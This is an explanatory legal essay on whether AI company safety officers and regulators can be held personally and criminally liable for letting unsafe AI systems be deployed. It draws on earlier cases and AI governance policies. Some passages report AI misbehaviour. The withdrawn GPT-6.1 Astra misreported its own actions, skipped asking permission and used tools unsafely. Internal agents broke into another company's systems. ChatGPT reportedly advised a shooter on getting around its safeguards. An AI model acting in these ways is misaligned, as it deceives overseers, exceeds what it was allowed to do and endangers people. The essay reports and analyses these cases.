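# Personal criminal liability of regulators and company safety officers for permitting unsafe AI deployment

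## Who approves an AI system, and what a criminal charge must prove

Personal criminal liability for unsafe AI deployment concerns whether a court can convict someone who knew that an AI system was dangerous and let it be deployed, either by release to the public or by use inside the company that built it. Prosecutors have charged people in comparable positions, including food executives over filthy warehouses, engineers over collapsed dams, scientists over an earthquake and health officials over infected blood. Few such cases have involved AI, so lawyers have to reason from the earlier ones.

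Safety officers and officials can both let an AI system go ahead. A safety officer is someone at an AI company whose approval or formal advice counts when the company decides whether to release a system or use it internally. This includes a chief executive who makes that decision. An official works for a public body with some power over AI, such as a regulator, a government testing institute or a ministry.

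### Safety officers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy on severe risks, staff test each of the company's most capable new models and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it has no veto. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to deploy the model and accepts whatever risk remains, and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an investigator should find its advice on file with the recorded approval.

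In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's danger thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the results, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment in scope. The difference might be loose wording in a blog post or a real change, which would matter to a prosecutor because it affects whose job it was to look.

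Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its approval process in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports and make the final decision on the deployment plans that depend on them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to the danger that competitors already pose.

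A Risk Report would be unusual evidence in a criminal trial. For each threat, Anthropic has to assess how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a disaster followed, the prosecution could use the report to show that two identifiable people had accepted a stated risk, and the defence could use it to show that they had weighed that risk. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

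Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, leaves approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and names no individual officer. All three policies are the companies' own rules, and breaking one is not in itself a crime.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Companies do sometimes use their power to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users accurately what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had improved on "model laziness", and Jain described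 a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up too easily.

Who made the decision is not public. Mint reports only that "the company decided". On paper, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate. The grounds also fit the Preparedness Framework a little awkwardly. The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Deception and overreach matter mainly as signs that safeguards against a misbehaving model might fail. So Astra seems to have missed an internal standard, not a published threshold. Still, after Astra it would be hard for anyone at OpenAI to argue in court that the release process has no way to stop a release.

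Jain said OpenAI holds models to a particularly high bar when it releases them to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That suggests a lower bar for models used only inside the company. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Mint. A safety officer who approves internal use may therefore be taking a bigger legal risk than one who approves a public release, even though internal use gets far less publicity.

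### Officials

In the United States and the European Union, no official has to license a general-purpose model before its release. The EU comes closest, with an AI Office in the European Commission that supervises these models under the EU AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and even have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. A release goes ahead unless the Commission uses these powers.

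The two best-known testing institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, have less power. They test models, often before release, under agreements with the companies. Neither institute had the power to forbid a launch when it was created. Their staff may well be the first people outside a company to learn that a model is dangerous, yet be able to do little except warn the company and their own government.

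State attorneys general can sue after a company breaks the law, but they do not approve anything in advance. The officials who can block an AI system mostly work for sector regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve many AI-based medical devices before anyone can sell them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a car whose driving software is defective.

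That may change. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would let regulators block commercial releases, as well as training and deployment inside the companies, where they judged the risk unacceptable. Such a law would protect the public, but it would also expose officials to prosecution. Without it, prosecutors can hardly blame a civil servant who had no power to block a model for failing to do so.

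### Who pays under the AI laws

Three laws now provide penalties for developers of the most capable models, and in all three the bill goes to the company.

- Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, the state attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Violations include failing to report a serious incident and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework.
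- Under New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, the attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A "provider" under the EU AI Act can be an individual, so a lone developer could receive a fine. An employee who signs off on an employer's model is not the provider. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but sets no penalty for employees who approve them.

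OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. Its section on responsibility names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe. The closest the section comes to naming individuals is the Irish company's board of directors, which oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes.

California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the statute. OpenAI publishes its Governance Framework for that purpose and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go further than the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. So a safety officer could break the company's well-known safety policy without putting the company in breach of SB 53. OpenAI's two documents are not fully separate, though, because the Governance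 Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work.

Federal law may also override some of the state laws. The commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden a good deal of state AI law.

In the same month, Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, complained in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that nothing yet makes the leaders of AI companies personally accountable in law. Tsetis pointed out that even the accord several AI leaders signed at the White House in September, which promises risk controls and independent audits, is voluntary. The complaint is right about the AI statutes but too broad about the law as a whole, because the ordinary law of homicide applies to people who work at AI companies as it does to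 everyone else.

### What prosecutors have to prove

In a civil case, a regulator or a victim seeks money or an order requiring the defendant to act, and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt to a much higher standard, and an individual who loses can go to prison. Either kind of case can target the company, a person, or both. Personal liability falls on a named individual and must be proved against that individual, so a prosecutor cannot add together what ten employees each knew and attribute the total to one of them.

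Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, starts from two elements, a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. For someone who approved an AI system, or failed to stop one, it helps to split the charge further. Prosecutors need:

- a duty that the law itself placed on the defendant, if the complaint is that the defendant did nothing;
- an act, such as signing an approval, or an omission, meaning a failure to act despite that duty;
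- a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), or for some offences gross negligence, a failure of care bad enough to deserve punishment even if the person never thought about the risk;
- causation, if the offence requires a result such as a death;
- the absence of a defence, and of any immunity, a rule that bars prosecution because of who the defendant is or in what capacity the defendant acted;
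- proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

A few offences need no proof of any mental state, and others apply when someone creates a danger, even if nobody is harmed.

When a user of an AI system kills someone, American law makes it very difficult to charge the safety officer as an accomplice, because an accomplice has to intend the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates the problem with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a court convicted three more. According to the government, FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it served them as it served everyone else, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. An AI company that offers the same model to millions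 of people looks much more like FedEx. In practice, prosecutors would therefore have to charge the safety officer with a separate offence, such as manslaughter, rather than with complicity in the user's murder.

No prosecutor appears to have charged a safety officer or an official for approving an AI system, though that is hard to establish for every country, and investigations often stay secret. In the closest American cases, prosecutors did not charge the people who approved the product. After three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, prosecutors in Indiana charged the company with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the car company or its engineers. They charged the backup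 driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security takes this as a sign of how hard it is to convict the makers of a technology without a clearly foreseeable harm. Prosecutors may also have charged the driver because a distracted driver is easier to prosecute.

### An invented example

The following case is fiction, made up to test each part of a charge on the same facts.

A company tests a new model with 80 novices, people without relevant training. Forty attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and forty attempt it without. Twelve of the first group succeed (30%), against five of the second (12.5%), so the model seems to more than double a novice's chances. But with groups this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in twenty, even if the model gave no help, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check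 for small samples. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the result is alarming or preliminary.

The company's rule calls for a delay after a result like this, but the safety lead signs off anyway and the company releases the model. The company also sends the results to a regulator. A case officer there could ask for a delay but only files the results.

Months later, a user of the model kills three people. The user might have managed this without the model, since five of the forty novices in the trial completed the task without it.

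## The duty to act: when doing nothing is a crime

In the invented example, the safety lead signed an approval. Signing is an act, and the law expects people to take care over what they do. The regulator's case officer filed some test results and did nothing more. Because that is an omission, a prosecutor would first have to show that the officer had a duty to act.

In the usual classroom case, a stranger watches a child drown in shallow water. In England and most American states the stranger commits no crime, even if the rescue would be easy. France and Germany punish people who fail to help in an emergency, but for a separate offence, not homicide.

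There are decent reasons for this reluctance. A ban on killing leaves people free to do anything else, but a general duty to prevent deaths would have no obvious limit, since most people could save somebody by giving more to charity. Nearly everyone alive fails to prevent any given death, so without a rule specifying who had to act, prosecutors could charge almost anyone. AI makes this problem worse because hundreds of employees, contractors and outside testers may see the same worrying result.

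### Where a duty comes from

Lawyers in common-law countries usually list four sources.

- A statute can create the duty directly, as when it requires parents to care for their children. The AI statutes in California, New York and the EU create duties too, but mostly for companies.
- A job can create it. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English railway company employed a gatekeeper to close a level crossing when trains came. The gatekeeper left the gate open and went to lunch, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. The defence argued that Pittwood had made promises only to the railway. The judge disagreed, because the job existed to protect the public, and Pittwood went down for manslaughter.
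- People can take a duty on voluntarily. In *R v Stone and Dobinson* (1977), a couple took in a sick relative, made a few feeble attempts to help, and let her die of neglect. The Court of Appeal upheld their manslaughter convictions.
- Someone who creates a danger, even by accident, has to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction for arson.

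*Miller* may matter a good deal for AI companies. A safety officer who signs off a model in good faith, and learns a month later that it helps people make poisons, looks a lot like the squatter who woke to find his mattress smouldering. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, so its duty might then be limited to warning people. No court appears to have applied *Miller* in this way, and the officer would argue that the company, not any one employee, created the danger.

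### Powers and duties

A legal power allows someone to act but, unlike a duty, does not require it. Under American law on stored communications, for example, a provider may give the authorities a user's messages in a life-threatening emergency but doesn't have to. Officials have many powers and too few staff to use them all, so a court can't treat every failure to use one as a crime. A Japanese case shows when a court might treat such a failure as criminal.

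### Akihito Matsumura and the contaminated blood

From July 1984 to June 1986, Akihito Matsumura ran the Biologics and Antibiotics Division of Japan's health ministry, which handled approvals of blood products. These included clotting factors made from human plasma, much of it American. People with haemophilia needed them, and doctors also gave one type, Factor IX, during surgery to liver patients, who bleed easily. Some of the plasma carried HIV, which heat treatment could inactivate.

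The Supreme Court of Japan's *2005 (A) 947* (2008) describes how warnings built up during 1985. In April the World Health Organization recommended heat-treated products for haemophilia patients. By July the ministry's own AIDS council had recognised AIDS in five haemophilia patients, four of whom had already died. In December the ministry approved heated Factor IX from two companies, Cutter Japan and Green Cross, which could make more than enough to replace their unheated versions. That month, members of two advisory bodies urged the ministry to stop the use of unheated products or cancel their approval, and Matsumura was among those who received the minutes.

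Matsumura left it to the companies to decide what to do with the unheated stock. In January and February 1986 Green Cross sold another 160 bottles of unheated Factor IX. Seven reached a hospital in Osaka, where in early April a doctor gave three of them to a liver patient who was having an operation. The patient caught HIV and died of AIDS in December 1995.

According to The Japan Times' *Ex-health official guilty in patient's AIDS death* (2001), prosecutors charged Matsumura with professional negligence over two deaths. The Tokyo District Court acquitted him over a haemophiliac who had received unheated products in May and June 1985, because too little was then known about HIV and how it spread through blood products. It convicted him over the liver patient. The judge found that by the end of 1985 Matsumura could have foreseen the consequences, and that the ministry could have stopped the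 unheated products without interrupting treatment because heated ones were available.

The WHO had made its recommendation before the haemophiliac was treated in May, so the court seems not to have considered one international warning enough to make inaction criminal. By the following April, patients had died, and there was written advice and a safe substitute.

The court sentenced Matsumura to one year in prison, suspended for two years. Prosecutors had asked for three years in prison. This was the first time a Japanese court had convicted an individual bureaucrat for a decision made in an official capacity. At the opening of the trial, Matsumura had denied making any "administrative mistakes that should be tried criminally" (The Japan Times, *Ministry official denies guilt in HIV affair*, 1997).

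On appeal, Matsumura's lawyers argued that he had no duty to act. They said officials may advise companies but are not obliged to. They also said that drug companies and doctors are mainly responsible for safe medicines, with the state's role only secondary, and that his division did not have the legal power to intervene.

The Supreme Court accepted a good part of this in March 2008. When an official fails to use a supervisory power, the official may have breached the duties of the job, or the state may owe compensation, but that alone does not make the official a criminal. The judges then gave three reasons why this case was different:

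- It was foreseeable, almost to the point of certainty, that the products would infect patients with HIV and that most patients who went on to develop AIDS would die.
- Doctors and patients could not tell a contaminated bottle from a clean one, so they could hardly protect themselves.
- The state had approved the products, and if it gave no clear instruction, companies and doctors would probably carry on using them.

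Together these made the danger serious enough to justify using the minister's emergency powers. The court held that the person in charge of the products then had a duty under criminal law. Matsumura could not issue a recall order alone, but he ran the responsible division and his job was to assist the minister, so he had to consult the other bureaus and press people to act. Urging companies to replace their stock voluntarily also counted as a proper measure. The judges added that Matsumura was not the only person responsible for the death, but that this did not excuse him. Three former presidents of Green Cross had already received prison sentences over the same patient's death.

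The trial judge had relied on the simpler ground that Matsumura alone had authority to act. The Supreme Court's reasoning applies more widely, because it also covers an official who can only ask others to act.

Eiji Uemura, a professor of administrative law, objected after the trial that many people each bear a small share of responsibility for a government decision, and that blaming one of them can become a witch hunt. The Japan Times' *HIV ruling opens bureaucratic can of worms* (2001) gives both sides of that argument. Uemura's concern is fair for a ministry where policy develops slowly from the bottom up. It has less force against the Supreme Court's reasoning, because much of Matsumura's duty was to raise the matter with others, which one person can do alone. Fujio Otani, a former official of the same ministry, said few people do this because anyone who keeps asking for changes gets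 a reputation as a troublemaker.

Matsumura's conviction is fairly weak support for prosecutions elsewhere, because Japan punishes ordinary professional negligence that causes death, while English manslaughter by negligence requires gross negligence. The case also took more than 11 years of investigations and trials, ending with the 2008 decision, according to The Japan Times' *Punishing bureaucratic neglect* (2008).

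Among today's AI regulators, staff of the European Commission's AI Office are probably closest to Matsumura's position, because the Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn. The Japanese court relied on powers the minister already had, so staff at the British and American testing institutes, which began without the power to stop a launch, seem to face much less risk of criminal liability.

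### An adviser without a veto

Many safety officers, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can advise but not decide. An adviser's duty comes from the job, so it is owed first to the employer. *Pittwood* shows that such a duty can also protect the public, but the defendant in that case controlled the railway gate himself, while an adviser does not control whether a system is deployed.

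The closest corporate case may be a 2009 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a conviction for aiding fraud by omission. The defendant, the head of legal affairs and internal audit at Berlin's public street-cleaning company, knew that the company was overcharging property owners but did not tell the chairman of the management board or the supervisory board, who could have stopped it. The court added that compliance officers will generally have a duty to prevent crimes that colleagues commit against outsiders in the course of business. The court did not need this remark to decide the case, and such a duty would not cover every careless release of a model, because not every careless release is a crime.

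On that view, a safety officer who clearly warns someone with the power to act, and does so in time, has usually done enough, even if that person ignores the warning. A vague memo, or one sent to a colleague who also lacks that power, would probably not be enough. The Japanese court went slightly further and expected Matsumura to press others, not just inform them. Neither decision required a call to the police or the press. A chief executive is in a harder position, because they report only to the board and make the final decision themselves.

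### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two of them family members at home and six of them students and staff at a school. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff reviewed the conversations, and the company banned the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

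OpenAI says the information it had in June 2025 did not meet its threshold for a police referral (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). In April 2026 the company described that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the 2025 test was similar, the word "imminent" may have been decisive, because someone can seriously plan a shooting without intending to carry it out soon. OpenAI has since told Canadian ministers that it would report the same account today under its revised protocol. Plaintiffs will no doubt use that, but a company does not admit that the law required a stricter rule by adopting one.

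On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled it. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or to someone in Lehane's chain of command, and alleges that Altman ratified it. It makes that claim "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for what a client believes but can't yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant.

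British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and relies on what whistleblowers told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post summarising the *Guardian*'s report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that politics or public relations played a part. His statement does not mention Altman by name. Altman has apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police. The dispute over reporting lines would matter in a criminal case, because a duty that comes from a job falls on whoever held the job.

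Canadian law almost certainly did not require a report. Canada imposes no general duty to tell the police about a planned crime. The Criminal Code makes an exception for treason, and a separate statute requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, but neither covers a chatbot user who talks about shooting people. A prosecutor would therefore have to find another legal basis for the duty.

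The Criminal Code requires anyone who undertakes to do something to do it if failing to may endanger life. Ontario's Court of Appeal held in *R v Browne* (1997) that the person must have made the commitment clearly and meant it to be binding. A general statement of company policy hardly meets that test. The Code also requires anyone who directs how other people work to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm to the workers or anyone else arising from that work. Parliament added this rule after an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. It applies to individuals, so it might reach a manager who directed the account reviews. But the harm at Tumbler Ridge arose from the shooter's attack, and a prosecutor could at most argue that the review failed to stop it.

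A duty based on having created the danger looks a little more promising, if press reports about the chats are right. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. But the reviewers did not build ChatGPT, and because two accounts were involved, it is unclear which of those exchanges they could have seen in June 2025.

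The staff who wanted to call the police are the least exposed to prosecution because, if the plaintiffs are right, they warned people who had the power to act. Any executive who overruled them would be more exposed, but prosecutors would still have to show that the executive had a legal duty to act before turning to whether a call would have prevented the attack.

By late September 2026 the law had not changed, and Bill C-34, the Canadian government's digital safety bill, was still before Parliament. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output, including encouragement of violence, and to direct users in certain crises to human help. Neither CityNews nor Bruno mentions a duty to tell the police. The bill would probably cover ChatGPT. However, its definition requires that a system be capable of simulating a lasting human-like relationship, and Osler's *When Does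 An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, a Canadian law firm's guide, finds that part uncertain.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Ottawa to change the Criminal Code as well. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences will be enough once C-34 gives AI companies legal duties. Diab has a point, because a failure to act can be criminal negligence in Canada only if the law imposed a duty to act, and C-34 would impose one on companies. To convict an employee, though, prosecutors would still have to show that the employee had a personal duty, such as the one on people who direct other people's work.

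### What a power to block would change

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for the government to have "the ability to block" dangerous models under "a well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Read literally, this would give officials the power to block models but no duty to use it. An official could decide not to block a dangerous training run and commit no offence.

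The rest of the plan would clarify much of an official's role. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training one of the most capable models or deployed one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, so someone at the agency would receive any bad results in writing. The process would also need a person or panel to make the decision, and a standard to apply. An official who received such results and let the training continue would look a lot like Matsumura at the end of 1985, with responsibility for the product, knowledge of the danger and a way to get it stopped.

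Amodei's fifth principle comes even closer to a duty. Under it, regulators could block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Proving that a model passed a threshold is easier than proving that its risk was "unacceptable".

Congress could create a clear duty to act by writing that the agency "shall" block any model above the threshold. An official who knowingly let one through would then have breached that duty. If Congress wrote "may" instead, a prosecutor would have to argue, as in Japan, that the danger had become so plain that doing nothing was indefensible. The British offence of breaching a duty to prevent death likewise applies only to officials who have such a duty.

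Other proposals would leave officials less exposed to liability. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government go to court to halt a system. An official's duty might then end with bringing the case, since a judge would make the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that requires the US testing centre to evaluate models before release but lets developers go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. Staff there would have a clear duty to test models but no power to block unsafe ones.

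Even a firm duty to block unsafe deployments would depend on companies reporting risks honestly. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. An official who relied on a misleading report would have a good defence.

### The safety lead and the case officer

Prosecutors would not need to rely on an omission to charge the safety lead over the release itself, because the lead signed it off. But if reports came in over the following months of users attempting the dangerous task, and the lead left the model running, *Miller* would support a second charge for failing to deal with a danger that the lead had helped to create. The company's rule about delay is not law, but it would be good evidence of what the lead's job required.

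The case officer's criminal liability depends on whether the officer had a duty to act. The officer could have asked for a delay, and the Japanese judges included such requests among the steps Matsumura should have tried. But that case involved near-certain infection and a minister with emergency powers. In the invented case, the test result might have been due to chance, the company had seen the same numbers, and the officer had no power to order a delay, so a court would probably find no criminal duty.

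If the agency had the power to block the release, the officer would face a greater risk of criminal liability, though the danger would still be much less certain than HIV in a bottle of plasma. The officer would only have needed to send the results to someone who could block the model, and would struggle to explain to a jury why they had not.

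## Knowing that a system is unsafe: knowledge, recklessness and gross negligence

Although the safety lead in the invented example saw the trial results and signed anyway, a prosecutor would still have to choose an offence, work out which state of mind it requires, and prove that the lead had it. The choice of offence can greatly affect the sentence. Brazil, for example, punishes aggravated intentional homicide with 12 to 30 years in prison and negligent homicide with one to three.

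Besides recklessness and gross negligence, lawyers mostly work with three terms.

- Someone intends a result if they aim at it. English juries may also find intention if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew that.
- Someone knows a fact if they are aware of it. Most ordinary American crimes require no more than this, according to Just Security, and the defendant doesn't have to know that the conduct was illegal. Some regulatory offences, such as those on export controls, also require wilfulness, which means knowing that the law forbids the conduct.
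- Wilful blindness stands in for knowledge when someone suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it.

A prosecutor could realistically allege recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk, or gross negligence, for which the court compares the safety lead with a competent person in the same job. Intention would not apply, because nobody would accuse the lead of wanting anyone to die, and deaths were far from certain.

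### What the safety lead knew

It is easy to prove that the lead knew the trial score, because the results and the signed approval are both on file. But that score only measures how eighty people performed. To work out the risk of a death, someone also has to estimate how many users would attempt the task, how often the model's safeguards would stop them, and whether people who succeed in a trial would also succeed at home. A lead who had never thought about these questions would not know the risk, despite knowing the score.

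The lead might also say that the result looked like a fluke, which is a reasonable view of such a small trial. But a lead who thought it was probably a fluke still accepted that it might be real. If the lead saw a one-in-three chance that the model really helped novices do something lethal, the lead was aware of a risk.

The argument would then move to whether the risk was justified. Surgeons perform operations that kill one patient in twenty, and nobody calls them reckless if the patient would otherwise die. The safety lead could point to the model's benefits, or argue that competitors' models already gave similar help. In English law, and usually in American law, the jury decides whether the risk was justified, based on the facts the defendant knew. So prosecutors don't normally have to prove that the lead thought the risk was too high. Evidence of that would still help them a great deal,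 and the company's rule about delay comes close to providing it. If the lead knew the rule, knew that the result triggered it, and signed without writing down a reason, a jury would probably find the risk unjustified.

Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI may protect developers, since a model can answer the same question differently each time and behave in ways its makers did not expect. That argument helps a safety lead who had no warning, but it is much less useful to someone who has seen the system's trial results, because a trial measures how often the unexpected behavior occurs. Courts want more than a vague sense that software can go wrong, but they don't expect a defendant to have foreseen the exact harm, such as which pedestrian would step in front of a drunk driver.

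With enough warnings, even a murder charge is possible. In California, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in an apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held that a killing like this is murder only if the defendant acted with "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another", and a judge later reinstated the jury's verdict.

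One ambiguous trial is a much weaker warning than 30 incidents with the same two dogs. But if the lead also ignored months of misuse reports, the comparison would start to look fair.

### The anaesthetist who didn't notice

A prosecutor who can't prove that the lead was aware of any risk can still try gross negligence. The leading English case is *R v Adomako* (1994). John Adomako was the anaesthetist during an eye operation when the patient's oxygen tube came off the ventilator, and he did not notice. When an alarm sounded about four and a half minutes later, he checked other equipment and gave the patient a drug, but he never checked the tube. The patient's heart stopped, and he died. A prosecution expert said that a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds.

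The House of Lords upheld Adomako's conviction for manslaughter. He had not realised that the patient was in danger from the tube, but that was no defence. The jury had to decide whether he had breached a duty of care to the patient, whether the breach caused the death, and whether, given the risk of death, his conduct was so bad that it amounted to a crime.

That last question is circular, because jurors must find a crime if the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. Lord Mackay, who gave the leading judgment, accepted this but did not think it made the test wrong. As a result, nobody can tell a safety officer in advance exactly how bad conduct must be to count as a crime. Later cases have narrowed the offence a little by requiring a serious and obvious risk of death, not just of injury.

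Gross negligence is harder to prove in AI cases because there is no broad agreement on what a competent safety lead does with an ambiguous trial of eighty novices. Anaesthetists largely agree on what a competent colleague does when a patient stops getting oxygen, so an expert could tell the jury how far Adomako had fallen short. The nearest substitutes for such agreement in AI are the company's own rule and its competitors' published policies, and a defence lawyer would find plenty of differences among those.

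### The optometrist who didn't look

Honey Rose, an optometrist in Ipswich, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test in February 2012. Photographs of the back of his eyes showed swelling, a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull. Rose did not look at them properly. She said she must have looked at pictures from an earlier visit by mistake. Five months later the boy died of a treatable build-up of fluid in the brain. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter.

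In *R v Rose* (2017) the Court of Appeal quashed an optometrist's manslaughter conviction. Rose had clearly failed in her job, which included a statutory duty to examine the eyes for signs of disease. But the court said the jury should have asked whether a competent optometrist who knew only what Rose knew at the time would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. What she would have learned by looking at the right photographs did not count. The judges worried that otherwise a doctor who skipped a routine check could be guilty of manslaughter over any fatal illness the check would have revealed.

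The case officer in the invented example might benefit from this if they filed the trial results unopened, which would put them in much the same position as Rose. An officer who read the results and then filed them did the job better but has a weaker defence, because that officer knew what was in them and a jury could ask what a competent official would have made of them.

*Rose* binds only English courts. Many American states have an offence of criminally negligent homicide, under which the test is whether the defendant should have been aware of the risk. That wording makes it easier for prosecutors to argue that a careful person would have checked for it.

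### The incentive to stay ignorant

The law may reward people for not finding out whether a system is dangerous. Suppose one company runs the novice trial and releases its model, while a competitor releases a similar model without any trial. If both models help someone to kill, prosecutors can show that the first company's safety lead had a written warning. They have very little evidence against the second company's lead, and in England *Rose* would prevent them from arguing that a proper trial would have revealed the danger. The law may also discourage safety officers from putting doubts in writing, because an email is evidence of what they knew, while a spoken remark leaves little evidence.

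A legal duty to test removes the incentive to avoid testing only if failing to test carries a serious penalty of its own. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic risk. But Rose also had a statutory duty to examine her patient's eyes, and breaking it did not make her guilty of manslaughter. Some offences avoid this problem because they don't require proof of knowledge.

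Wilful blindness is the other usual reply. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A safety lead who commissioned an outside review of the model without disclosing the novice trial would be in a position close to the fryer company's.

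The doctrine applies to people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, but not to someone who skips a test to save money and never thinks about what it might reveal. It would be useful against the safety lead because the first trial had already raised the suspicion. If the lead then cancelled a larger follow-up to avoid seeing a worse result, the cancellation would be evidence of guilt. *Rose* would not help the lead, who would have had the kind of warning sign that Rose never saw.

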